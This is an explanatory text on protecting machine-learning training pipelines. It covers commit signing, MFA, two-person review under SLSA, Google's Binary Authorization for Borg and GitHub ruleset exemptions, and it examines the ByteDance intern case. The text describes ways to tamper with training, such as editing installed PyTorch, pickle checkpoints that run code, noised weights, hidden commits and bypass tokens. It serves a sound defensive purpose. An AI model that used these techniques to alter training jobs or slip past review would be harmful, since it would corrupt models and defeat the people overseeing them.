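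People who download a finished model often have no access to the team's repository, so a developer can sign the model itself. She hashes each file, including the weights and the chat template, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user who has her public key can then verify that every file is the one she signed, even if it came from a mirror.

With such signatures, an attacker who had the tokens that Lasso found could still have uploaded new weights to Meta's organisation, but could not have signed them as Meta unless the signing key was stored beside the token. The signatures would have protected only users whose programs refused unsigned files. Guix, for example, rejects any ready-made binary that lacks a signature from a key the user has approved.

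Guix users can also rebuild many packages from source and compare the results bit for bit, so they do not have to trust the signer. Few model users can do the same, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and parallel arithmetic often gives slightly different weights. Most have to trust the signer's claim about which code and data produced the model.

### How many developers sign

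Machine learning had the lowest commit-signing rate of the four fields that Sharma and Kancherla compared. They counted commits from April 2020 to December 2024 in 15 popular repositories per field, excluding commits made by bots or through GitHub's website.

| Field | Commits with a valid signature | Committers with at least one signed commit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2.55% | 82 of 1,723 |
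| Databases | 5.95% | 160 of 2,504 |
| Web development | 12.77% | 134 of 1,255 |
| Security | 28.35% | 173 of 936 |

The machine learning group included TensorFlow, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers, which many other projects build on. Signing became more common after GitHub introduced its labels in 2021, but it fell again after early 2023 in machine learning, security and web development. Sharma and Kancherla could not explain the decline. Their method counts only commits on the main branch, so it misses a contributor's signed commits if they were squashed. The repositories are also public, so the figures may not describe how AI companies treat their private training code.

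Kalu and colleagues found much higher rates among 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations. Fourteen said their teams required internal contributors to sign commits, although three of the 14 described the requirement as optional. These were specialists, some of them from the organising committee of a cloud software conference, so they probably sign commits more often than most developers do.

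Even these teams rarely checked the signatures, and only four of the 18 described rigorous verification before a build. One engineer, whose whole team signed, said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." An unchecked signature can still help an investigator later, but it does not block a forged commit. The most common complaint was that keys were difficult to manage.

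Official rules on signing can be stricter than practice. *SEGAS-00009 Signing code commits* (Home Office, 2024) requires UK Home Office developers to sign every commit, and every repository to enforce this, so that the department can trace each change to a person. ILIAS (2025), an open-source learning platform, told its developers that accounts without MFA would lose access, but it only encouraged them to sign commits. Its reading list did include an article on the PHP attack.

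### Signing when MFA is already on

The day after the attack became public, Lerdorf wrote that the PHP project could require signatures for its main repository, but three years later it still did not require them. In April 2024 Rethans (2024) asked PHP's developers whether it should require them, and one replied that he had thought it already did.

Another developer, Ilija Tovilo, questioned which attacks signing would prevent. If an attacker takes over a GitHub account, GitHub will sign whatever the attacker commits through its website, or the attacker can register a new key. An attacker who steals an SSH key that the developer uses for both pushing and signing can also do both. Tovilo concluded that a signature rule mainly helps when someone has stolen a credential that can push but not sign, such as an SSH key used only for pushing or an access token.

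That exception matters to machine learning teams because MFA does not protect against stolen tokens. Someone who finds a token in public code can use it to upload a commit, but the token does not contain the engineer's signing key, so a branch that requires signatures would reject an ordinary push made with it. This protection fails if the platform signs commits for whoever holds the token.

Rowan Tommins replied to Tovilo that signatures also limit the damage after a break-in. Without them, an attacker with one stolen account can push commits in anyone's name, and investigators have to check every commit in the repository. If every commit is signed, an attacker with a stolen key can sign only as its owner, and investigators can search for the commits signed with it. Jakub Zelenka added that they would also know whose access to revoke. Tovilo accepted both points as fair but doubted that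 reviewers look more closely at commits from some authors than from others.

The events of 2021 support Tommins's view. Popov first revoked the access of the person named in the commit, then suspected that the server had been compromised, and only later found the password logins. If Lerdorf and Popov had always signed their work, the two unsigned commits would have stood out immediately.

Requiring MFA for password logins would probably have stopped the attack, since the attacker seems to have had only passwords. A server rule that accepted only commits signed with listed keys would probably have stopped it too, unless the same passwords also let people change the list. MFA is the better choice for a team that can introduce only one of these controls, because it also protects the account in other ways.

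### Stolen keys and malicious signers

Anyone who steals a signing key can make valid signatures with it. PHP's guide therefore tells developers to protect the key file with a passphrase, so that a thief who copies the file can't use it without knowing the passphrase. But GPG caches the passphrase for ten minutes by default, and the guide explains how to extend this to eight hours. Malware on the developer's laptop could use the key during that time. A hardware device that requires a touch for each signature makes this harder.

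Expiry dates on signing keys offer limited protection, because anyone with the private key and its passphrase can change the date. Guix ignores them. If a thief takes a developer's laptop, another authorised developer removes the stolen key from the list of authorised keys, and Guix then rejects any commit that builds on that change and is signed with the key. The thief could still build on an older commit that lists the key. Users who have already fetched the removal would refuse the thief's version because it does not descend from theirs, but users who have not fetched it could accept that version.

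None of this stops an authorised developer who means harm, and Courtès states that Guix ultimately trusts its authorised developers. The 2024 PHP discussion took place days after the discovery of a backdoor in xz, a compression tool. One participant pointed out that an active xz maintainer had planted it. That maintainer could have signed every commit with a genuine key. Larry Garfield argued in the same discussion that every change to PHP should need approval from someone other than its author.

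## How Google and the SLSA standard enforce two-person approval

Google already applies the rule that Garfield wanted for PHP. It keeps most of its source code in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and a system's owners must approve any change to it. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, a single repository makes the rule easier to enforce because all changes pass through one point.

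In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues treat code review as a form of multi-party authorization, which requires more than one person to consent to a sensitive action. They insist that review be mandatory because an attacker would skip an optional one. They also expect the reviewer to understand the change or ask its author to explain it. Otherwise, people gradually start approving changes without reading them, which engineers call rubber-stamping.

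*Protecting programmatic access to user* (2019) explains that Google's definition of insider risk includes outsiders who use an employee's stolen credentials. The review rule works the same way against a dishonest engineer and a credential thief, because the reviewer examines the change and does not need to know which of them wrote it.

The two-person rule is weaker for outside code. When Google imports an open source package, it checks that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often has no comparable review of every change the package's developers made. A machine learning team that builds on PyTorch or Transformers has the same gap.

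### Configuration treated as code

Like Sculley and colleagues, Spradlin and colleagues want people to review configuration as rigorously as code, and they observe that few organisations do. An engineer who would never build a production program from a modified copy on her own machine may still deploy a new setting without saving it to version control or asking anyone to review it. Such a setting could connect a company's public website to a test system.

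Spradlin and colleagues argue on practical grounds that a team can reuse its existing code review for settings in the repository, whereas changes to a live system often need a separate approval system. A team that edits its system prompt in a web console would have to move the prompt into the repository or build a second approval step into the console. Spradlin and colleagues concede that some configuration cannot be handled as code.

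### Binary Authorization for Borg

An engineer can bypass a repository's review rule by running a program that never went through the repository. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks programs just before they start. Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres, launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

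BAB's check depends on a provenance statement created when the program is built. After engineers have reviewed and submitted the source code, a locked-down build system turns it into a program and signs the statement, which lists the sources, dependencies, build parameters and a hash of the result. A later request to run the program on Borg specifies the container, its settings and the service identity it will use. Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether the request meets the policy for that service. If it does, the controller gives the program a certificate to prove its identity to other Google services. Otherwise, Borg does not start the program.

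By default, the policy accepts only code submitted to the repository, which generally means reviewed code. Google must also be able to trace the container to human-readable source, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The same rule covers configuration, including command-line flags. Under such a policy, if an engineer tried to start the brevity team's job with `--brevity_weight=2.0`, the request would fail because nobody had reviewed that flag.

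Spradlin and colleagues call this principle "Verify Artifacts, Not Just People". An engineer who is authorized to start a program may still choose the wrong version or intend harm. The verifier must also check any build parameters that the user could choose. The GCC compiler, for example, has a flag that replaces named symbols in a program, so whoever sets it can completely change the program's behaviour without editing the source.

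Each service's owners write its policy, and policy changes go through code review like any other change. BAB also re-examines running programs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

These protections vary by service. Testing and development jobs without access to sensitive data can run under looser rules, and in rare cases a service with an approved exception can turn BAB off. The evidence comes from Google itself and shows that a company can run such a check on an enormous scale, but Google does not say how many attacks or mistakes the check has stopped.

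### Emergency overrides

During an outage, engineers may need to run code before anyone can review it. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of redirecting traffic away from a failing server when the normal release process would take too long. Google therefore lets a developer bypass the deployment check with an emergency flag and a written justification. Engineers call this a "breakglass" procedure, after the glass over a fire alarm.

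BAB logs the details, including the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check looks for programs that started this way and are still running.

An attacker can use the same flag, so during an override Google relies on detecting misuse instead of preventing it. That works only if somebody reads the alerts promptly, and some harms cannot be undone even then. A team can withdraw a bad system prompt within minutes of an alert, but it cannot recover model weights that a program has already copied to an outside server. Spradlin and colleagues add that overrides must be rare, because investigators cannot pick out one malicious use among hundreds of routine ones.

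### The four levels of the SLSA source track

Google put the main ideas behind BAB into a public specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), which an industry group now maintains. Version 1.0 covered only building software from source. SLSA (2025) presented a "source track" for public review, covering changes to the source itself. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added this track. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it.

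| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in version control | Every version has a fixed, unique name |
| 2 | Preserve the history of each branch and issue a record of every change | Others can see who changed what, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches without a break | Others can verify that the rules were in force |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches | No one person can change the source alone |

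At Level 2, the platform must reject any attempt to move a branch to a commit that does not descend from the current one. This blocks the downgrade attack that Courtès described, as long as the platform itself can be trusted. The platform must also record each change when it happens, along with the identity of the account that made it. A forged author name like those in the PHP attack would then conflict with the record.

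Level 3 adds what SLSA calls continuity. If an administrator turns off a rule, pushes a change and turns the rule back on, the organisation can no longer claim an unbroken record for that rule and must restart the claim from a later commit. Users can check such claims in a signed summary that the platform issues for each commit, and the brevity team could have its launcher reject commits without a suitable summary. The specification lists level labels for these summaries only up to 3, although the track has four levels, which may be an oversight.

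### What Level 4 requires

SLSA defines a trusted person as someone the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If a trusted person uploads a change, a different trusted person must review it, and if anyone else uploads it, two trusted people must. On the brevity team, the engineer needs one colleague's approval to change the weight, but a visiting student without approval rights needs two.

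The approvals must cover the final version. If the engineer changes 0.2 to 0.3 after her colleague has approved, somebody must review the new value.

Each approval also applies to only one context, normally one branch of one repository. A colleague may reasonably approve a weight of 2.0 on an experimental branch, but that approval does not allow anyone to move the change to "main", where it would affect the model that people use. SLSA allows exceptions for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from reviewed code.

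The platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting a change will do. A diff is enough for text, but an ordinary diff shows a changed image or program file as meaningless data. SLSA suggests displaying the image itself, or the verified provenance of a binary file. Provenance could also help with model checkpoints, because a reviewer can't read a billion changed weights but can see which commit and dataset produced them and ask why either one has changed.

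An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person approval, such as a program that moves code between repositories or GitHub's Dependabot, which updates dependencies. No single person should be able to change the robot's identity or code. However, SLSA's catalogue of threats includes an attacker compromising an exempt robot, a risk that any team using the exemption accepts. It recommends requiring two human reviewers anyway.

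Reviews "should" cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, which is a weaker obligation than "must". A reviewer could decide in good faith that a reward weight is not relevant to security. A machine learning team therefore needs its own instruction that reviewers check any setting that affects the model's behaviour.

SLSA's case for Level 4 cites an incident at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with repository access pushed a malicious commit that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught it. But the specification states that collusion, deliberately deceptive code and rubber-stamping are "not currently addressed".

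### MFA in the drafts and in version 1.2

Earlier versions of SLSA did require MFA. *SLSA*, a guide by the Linux company SUSE, quotes an older Level 4 rule that required every recorded change to have at least one identity verified in two steps. A working draft available in July 2024 went further, requiring MFA "or its equivalent" for reviewers and for every account that could modify the source or the project's configuration. The stated aim was to make an attacker compromise two members' accounts to publish code.

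A later SLSA draft kept the MFA requirement but did not require two-person review at any level. Version 1.2 requires two-person review at Level 4 but has no MFA requirement at any level. The platform must identify and authenticate people, but a password alone would seem to satisfy that. Two-factor authentication appears only as an example of how a platform might protect its administrators' accounts.

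In *Possible clarification required for source track's "strong authentication"*, adityasaky had objected that the draft rule assumed a website where people log in to edit code or settings. The objection was also that it was unclear how the rule would apply to a host such as git.kernel.org, or what would count as an equivalent. It is unclear whether this led to the removal.

SLSA version 1.2 lists, as future considerations, bans on second factors that attackers can phish and on access tokens of the kind Lasso found in public code. Until SLSA adopts such rules, a repository can reach Level 4 while its reviewers log in with reused passwords. This makes two-person review much weaker, because an attacker needs only two passwords. A team should set its own MFA rule alongside Level 4.

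### Approvals that outlive the change

SLSA's requirements still depend on a few settings on the hosting platform. One of them cancels approvals when the diff changes. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends this setting to guard against a "just-in-time attack" shortly before the merge.

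That setting leaves another gap. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but it treats whoever opened the request as the author. An engineer can therefore push a commit to a colleague's open request and approve it herself. To prevent this, a team can require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub describes this option as a compromise for complex requests because it leaves older approvals in place. If the team requires two approvals, a late edit could then go through after only one person has reviewed it. A team can close both gaps by using the two settings together.

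GitHub has also had to fix how it counted approvals. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that users could create a merge commit on their own machine, add unreviewed changes to it and push it to a protected branch. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents match those of the merge GitHub would have made. It also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit.

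An attacker can also hide a change in a branch's history. Suppose a pull request contains one commit that sets the brevity weight to −0.2 and another that sets it back. The overall diff is empty, so the reviewer sees nothing wrong, but an ordinary merge adds both commits to the history of "main". If the launcher accepts any commit in that history, the attacker can ask it to train from the bad one. SLSA's remedy is to squash each pull request into one reviewed commit. Squashing conflicts with required signatures, and GitHub still documents the limit on squashing other people's pull requests that PHP's developers discussed in 2021.

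If a reviewer requests changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection unless the team restricts who may do so.

### Named owners for sensitive files

By default, GitHub accepts an approval from anyone with write access, even someone who has never worked on the file. A team can instead name owners in a CODEOWNERS file. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that an administrator can then require an owner's approval before a merge. The brevity team might name the people who understand its reward function as owners of the configuration file, and assign others to the launcher and the system prompt.

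The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too, as a participant pointed out in a discussion on GitLab, which has a similar feature. Otherwise, an attacker could add herself to the list in a pull request that any colleague may approve, then approve changes to the sensitive file as its owner.

Exemptions by file type are also risky. SLSA describes a project that skips review for documentation, defined as any file ending in ".md". An attacker then submits a malicious program called `help.md`. Such a rule is riskier for machine learning teams, because some keep their system prompts in `.md` files.

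### Administrators and other exemptions

GitHub lets a team apply branch rules to administrators, but an administrator who can edit the rules can temporarily turn them off. An organisation can make this harder by setting its rules centrally. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, rules created for the whole organisation cannot be edited in a single repository's settings, but the organisation's own administrators can still change them. Google's approach is stronger because a change to a BAB policy also needs a reviewer.

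Colleagues can at least watch for changes to the rules. Anyone who can read a repository can see its active rules, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, so a simple program could compare them with an approved copy every few minutes and send an alert if they differ.

Since September 2025, GitHub has offered two forms of exemption. A standard bypass requires a person to override the rule deliberately, which leaves prominent traces in the audit log. With the newer "exempt" status, GitHub silently skips the rule. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends this status for trusted automation that makes many changes. An attacker who stole the automation's token could push an unreviewed change without triggering the usual signals. Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to exempt individual accounts (GitHub, *Repository rulesets user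 bypass and branch renaming*, 2026). They no longer need to create a team for one exemption, but this makes exemptions easier to grant.

### An invented calculation of account takeovers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people can merge changes, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance of at least one takeover is

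1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If one account is enough to change the code, an attacker has an opportunity in about 63% of years.

With two-person review, the attacker needs to hold two accounts at once. The 200 people form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. For any one pair, the chance that both people lose their accounts in the same year is 0.005², or 0.000025. If an attacker holds each account for a week, the two periods overlap only when the takeovers begin within seven days of each other, which has a chance of about 2 × 7/365, or 0.038. Multiplying these gives

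19,900 × 0.000025 × 0.038 ≈ 0.019

This is strictly the expected number of overlapping pairs, but at such a low value it nearly equals the probability. The yearly risk therefore falls from 63% to about 2%.

Small changes in the team's practice can change this result substantially. If the team takes 30 days to notice a takeover, the risk rises from 2% to 7% or 8%. If five of the 200 people own the reward configuration and one of them must approve each change to it, only 985 pairs include an owner, and the risk for that file drops to about 0.1%. Exempting four administrators from review would roughly double the total risk, because an attacker would need only one of their accounts, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%.

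The assumption that account takeovers are independent is doubtful. One phishing campaign can target the whole team, and one compromised login system can expose everyone. In 2021, Popov suspected that PHP's user database had leaked, which would have given an attacker many passwords at once. If the hypothetical team has even a 3% chance of such an event each year, that is more likely than two unrelated takeovers.

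The calculation also leaves out two cases that don't require a stolen password. Two employees can agree to approve a bad change, and one employee may control both a personal account and a robot account with approval rights.

Most importantly, an attacker with one account can submit a disguised change and hope that an honest reviewer approves it. If reviewers approved one in ten such changes, the yearly risk would be

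1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.1)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

This risk is 9.5%, nearly five times the risk from two simultaneous takeovers, so the rule's security depends heavily on how often reviewers detect bad code.

### Delay and the replies to it

Contributors to SLSA postponed two-person review after a long disagreement, and three of them proposed it again in April 2025 (SLSA, 2025). They considered it the strongest control against many of the threats to source code and noted that companies often adopt it early. Because a small project may have only one maintainer, they placed the requirement at the highest level, so that such projects can still reach Level 3. They also suggested that reviewers concentrate on security instead of debating matters such as variable names.

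Requiring another review after every edit was also controversial. An early version, reproduced in SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, recommended cancelling old approvals but did not require it, because it would reduce productivity. Version 1.2 requires a fresh review at Level 4. The delay is reasonable for a reward weight, where a one-character edit can reverse the effect.

On a busy branch, the delay can become unworkable. SLSA gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour. The branch then changes about once a minute, so a reviewer who wants to see the exact result has only that long to read it. Large teams instead collect approved changes on a temporary branch and merge them together, in what SLSA calls a merge train. The platform must confirm that the result contains the approved changes and nothing else.

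Two sensible changes can interact badly when combined, and nobody reviews the exact combination. Suppose one engineer doubles the brevity weight from 0.2 to 0.4 while another halves the scale of the learned reward. Each reviewer approves a modest adjustment, but the two changes together make brevity four times as important relative to the learned reward. Tests on the combined version would catch this only if they checked the balance between the two terms.

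Deployment checks can be slow and produce unhelpful errors. Spradlin and colleagues report that Google's policy engine used to look up provenance in a database by the hash of each file. Many different builds had produced an empty file, so the engine found millions of records for it. Checking them took far longer than the target of 100 milliseconds, and when a search failed, the engineer learned only that none of the records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend keeping the provenance with the file and giving engineers error messages that explain how to fix the problem.

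Lees and Chuvakin write that when Google introduced the check, it first recorded violations without blocking anything. This avoided disruption, but staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the rules almost from the start.

Two-person review is harder to apply to machine learning because researchers may try dozens of settings in a week and discard nearly all of them. Google says that human review before deployment does not suit "iterative development of machine learning code" and that it uses alternative controls, which it does not describe. One workable compromise is to let researchers run experiments without review but keep the resulting checkpoints away from users. If an experiment succeeds, the team reviews the settings and repeats the run from the approved commit. For a large model, that second run could cost millions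 of dollars, so the team would have to require review before the first one.

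## Tampering with training jobs at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a research team's training jobs. He had a legitimate login to the team's systems. Much of what former colleagues accuse him of happened on shared machines, where a change can take effect without a commit, signature or approval.

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts about it spread on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that the posters described a trainee who injected code, altered parameters and allegedly caused up to $10 million in damage. On 19 October ByteDance stated that an intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks. It denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects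 or large models. It also said that claims of 8,000 GPUs being involved (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) and of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated".

According to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, ByteDance alleged in an internal notice of 5 November that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of frustration over how the team shared its resources. A Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to an unnamed insider cited by Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, the company sued because the intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

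Legal experts thought the claim matched direct losses such as wasted computing, TechNode reported. By a rough calculation assuming $2 per GPU-hour, the rumoured 8,000 GPUs would cost about $23 million over two months, whereas the $1.1 million claimed would pay for about 380.

The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg read the ruling and reported that he also forfeits his wages, as the same site relayed in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The intern describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in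 mid-October 2026.

### The intern's reply and his colleagues' statement

On 12 October 2026 the intern gave his own account on a podcast. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares it with the other accounts. He admitted stopping or stalling another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program he had generated with GPT. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their jobs, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He denied touching anyone else's experiments. He said he had apologised at an internal meeting in July 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the repeated denials that ByteDance's insider described.

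Former colleagues published a long statement the same day, with extracts from code and internal records. Five people had signed it by 16 October, including two joint first authors on Goku, a video generation project that they say he attacked. The five accounts agree that he interfered with training but differ on almost everything else.

| Account | Period | Alleged or admitted acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
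| ByteDance's public statement, October 2024 | Not given | Malicious interference with training tasks | None on commercial projects, online business or large models |
| ByteDance's internal notice, November 2024 | June and July 2024 | Writing and altering code to attack training | Wasted resources |
| Anonymous posts, October 2024 | About two months | Injected code and altered parameters | 8,000 GPUs, losses of up to tens of millions of dollars |
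| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | Altered libraries and weights, a backdoor in a checkpoint, stopped processes | Two projects, with months of lost work |
| The intern, October 2026 | About ten days | Stopping or stalling one person's programs | That person's experiments only |

The intern's admission and the finding of breach of contract are the best-established parts of the record. The colleagues' statement is much more specific than ByteDance's notices, and its signatories can be held accountable for it, but they worked on the affected projects and no court has ruled on their allegations. ByteDance itself described "writing and altering code" over two months, which goes beyond five manual stoppages. The discussion below treats the colleagues' allegations as possible attacks on any shared training cluster, whether or not they happened at ByteDance as described.

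### Altered libraries

Most of the code a training program runs comes from libraries its team did not write, such as PyTorch, and each machine usually stores its own installed copy of them. According to the statement, a team member found on 30 July 2024 that someone had edited the installed copy of PyTorch on one of Goku's machines.

The edit changed a component that divides the training data among many processes. Normally every process shuffles the dataset with the same random seed and takes a different slice of the result, so together they cover each example once. The altered version took its seed from the machine's clock, so each process shuffled differently and the slices overlapped.

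The program would keep running after such a change. If K processes each take a random 1/K of the data, the share of examples that none of them reads in one pass is

(1 − 1/K)ᴷ ≈ 0.37

for any large K. More than a third of the data would drop out of each pass, and other examples would appear two or three times. If only one process in a hundred used the altered file, the loss would be about 1%, which a team could easily put down to chance. In either case nobody could repeat the run exactly, because the clock would give a new seed each time.

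### Checkpoints that run code

Some checkpoint formats can carry a program as well as data. PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include function calls. Whoever makes the file can use such a call to run a command as soon as a colleague loads the checkpoint, with that colleague's permissions.

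The former colleagues allege an attack of this general kind, in which a checkpoint opened a login backdoor and later attacks started automatically. Lv noted in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that an early rumour also involved malware connected with Hugging Face.

A safer format contains no instructions. A safetensors file, for example, has a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. PyTorch has also restricted pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only a short list of harmless operations, whereas in mid-2024 programmers had to request that restriction.

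Neither measure detects altered weights. The statement describes an earlier incident in LlamaGen, an image generation project led by another intern, which used a ready-made language model to interpret its prompts. Someone had allegedly mixed random noise into that model's weights and then rescaled them to their original overall magnitude, so a check on magnitude alone would miss the change. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which retells the statement, describes weeks of fruitless adjustments to the training settings. The problem disappeared when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face, but nobody found the cause at the time. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have shown at once that they differed.

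### Interference with running jobs

The intern admits to only one method, which needs no change to the training code or the model. In a large job, each process calculates an update from its own slice of the data, and the processes combine their updates before any takes the next step. If one process stops, the others wait for it until the job times out.

The team then restarts from the last checkpoint and loses all training done since. With 400 GPUs and a checkpoint every two hours, a stoppage at a random moment wastes an average of one hour per GPU, or 400 GPU-hours, plus the time spent waiting and restarting. The former colleagues say Goku's training at first failed every day or two and later could hardly run for two or three hours.

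Faults like these resemble ordinary hardware problems. According to the statement, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the jobs in shifts around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. The former colleagues allege that the intern belonged to the group investigating the faults and changed his code in response to what he learned there. The colleagues had opened the discussion to everyone involved because they trusted one another.

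### Where the protected branch ends

Suppose that the brevity team protects "main" with MFA, required signatures and two-person review. The launcher fetches the approved commit, which sets the brevity weight to 0.2, and starts training on a machine that several colleagues can log in to. One of them could edit the fetched copy of the configuration before the program reads it, or edit PyTorch, which is installed in another directory. The repository's only reference to PyTorch would be the line `import torch`, which is the same whichever version of the library the machine loads.

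Pinning the library to a specific version number would not help much, because an edited copy still has the old number. File dates are also unreliable, because the former colleagues allege in their statement that a script restored the dates and ownership of the files it replaced.

MFA would not have kept out an intern with his own valid login, but it does make login records better evidence, because a colleague who knows only the intern's password cannot easily log in as him. After the discovery of 30 July, the ByteDance team checked login records and found that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in to it, according to the statement. The intern said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found suspicious scripts in the intern's personal directory.

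Signatures could also have helped the investigators. The statement reproduces what it presents as one of the intern's commits from March 2024, taken from the company's internal GitLab. A valid signature would be much stronger evidence that he made the commit than an author name is, and a missing one could have helped to clear him if someone else had used his name.

Review could have stopped the alleged changes only if the machines had refused to run anything that had not been through it.

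### A launcher that checks the whole job

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg does this kind of check before a program starts. A machine learning team can build a smaller version into its launcher, as long as researchers cannot start jobs on the cluster any other way. The launcher first checks that the requested commit is an approved version of "main". It then builds a container image or fetches one from a trusted build system. The image packages the code with PyTorch and every other library, so a single hash of the image covers all those files.

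Next, the launcher resolves the configuration. Settings usually come from several places, with defaults in the code, values in a file and overrides on the command line, and the last one read wins. A record of the file alone can therefore be wrong. The launcher should work out the final value of every setting and note its origin:

```
brevity_weight: 2.0       # command line, replaces 0.2
learning_rate: 0.00001    # configuration file
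random_seed: 1234         # default in code
```

In the invented case, the engineer or a colleague could make the change shown in the first line without anyone noticing. With this record, the launcher can reject the job or send the override to a second person for approval.

The launcher also verifies the hashes of the dataset and the starting checkpoint, as the brevity team already does, and rejects checkpoints in formats that can run code. It can combine everything into one fingerprint:

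F = SHA-256(commit ‖ image ‖ resolved configuration ‖ data ‖ checkpoint)

Here each item stands for its own hash. A colleague approves F, and the launcher starts a job only if its F matches the approved value. If the engineer changes the weight, the data or one library file after approval, F changes and the approval no longer applies.

Someone could tamper with a training job in the weeks after it passes its launch checks, so the job should run from a read-only image, under its own identity, on machines where researchers cannot log in and edit files. Long jobs restart often and reload the libraries and a checkpoint each time, so the launcher has to repeat its checks at every restart. It also needs to record the hash of each checkpoint when the job saves it. Otherwise someone could replace the file unnoticed between a crash and the restart.

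Engineers sometimes have good reasons to intervene in a live run, for example to lower the learning rate after a jump in the training error. A second person should approve any such change, and the launcher should add it to the record. The same rule should apply to stopping another person's job. According to the intern, both he and the colleague he objected to were shutting down other people's programs, and the colleague had administrator rights that let him do it openly. Neither would have had a reason to do this if the scheduler had enforced each person's share of the GPUs.

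Requiring two people to stop a run would be dangerous if the run was going wrong, as one at OpenAI did in 2019 while its researchers slept. One workable rule lets any member of a project pause its run alone, under their own name and after saving a checkpoint, but requires two people to restart it with different settings.

If the former colleagues are right about the altered library, a launcher like this would have detected the change at the first launch after the edit. It would not have prevented the stoppages that the intern admits unless the cluster also restricted who could end a job. It also does not protect against its own administrators, who can change the launcher or the machines it runs on. Changes to the launcher therefore need two-person review too, and few people should have permission to make them.

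### The cost to research speed

Researchers object that waiting for approvals would slow down experiments, most of which they discard anyway. Locked machines also slow debugging, because a researcher can no longer log in, add a line to a library and see what happens.

The usual reply is to tighten the rules as a run becomes more expensive or gets closer to release. A simple calculation gives a starting point for the cost. If a review costs c in staff time, a proposed run has a serious error with probability p, and a reviewer notices such an error with probability q, then review pays for itself when the run's cost C satisfies

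C > c / (p × q)

With invented values of $50 for c, 5% for p and 20% for q, the threshold is $5,000, or 2,500 GPU-hours at $2 each. The formula leaves out harm to users, so a run whose model may be released needs review even if it costs less than the threshold.

However, rules based only on cost and release would have given the least protection to the work the former colleagues describe. LlamaGen was an intern's research project and used no more than 100 GPUs. ByteDance maintained that the interference had not affected its commercial projects. Small projects also share storage and machines with large ones, so an attacker can practise on a small project and then move to a large one.

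The answer is to grade the human approvals and keep the automatic checks everywhere. Hashing a few gigabytes of libraries takes seconds, and recording the resolved configuration takes no effort from the researcher. For a trial run, the launcher can even save a snapshot of code that the researcher has not committed yet. One possible scale looks like this:

| Run | What the launcher checks | Who approves |
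|---|---|---|
| Trial below $5,000 | Hashes of libraries, data and checkpoints; full record of code and settings | Nobody |
| Larger research run | The same, and the code must come from a protected branch | One colleague, before launch and before any live change |
| Run whose model may reach users | The same, and every input must meet this level's rules | A named owner of the reward configuration, before launch and before any live change |

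Researchers who need to edit libraries can do so on separate machines with their own copies of the data, where a mistake or a malicious change cannot affect a colleague's job.

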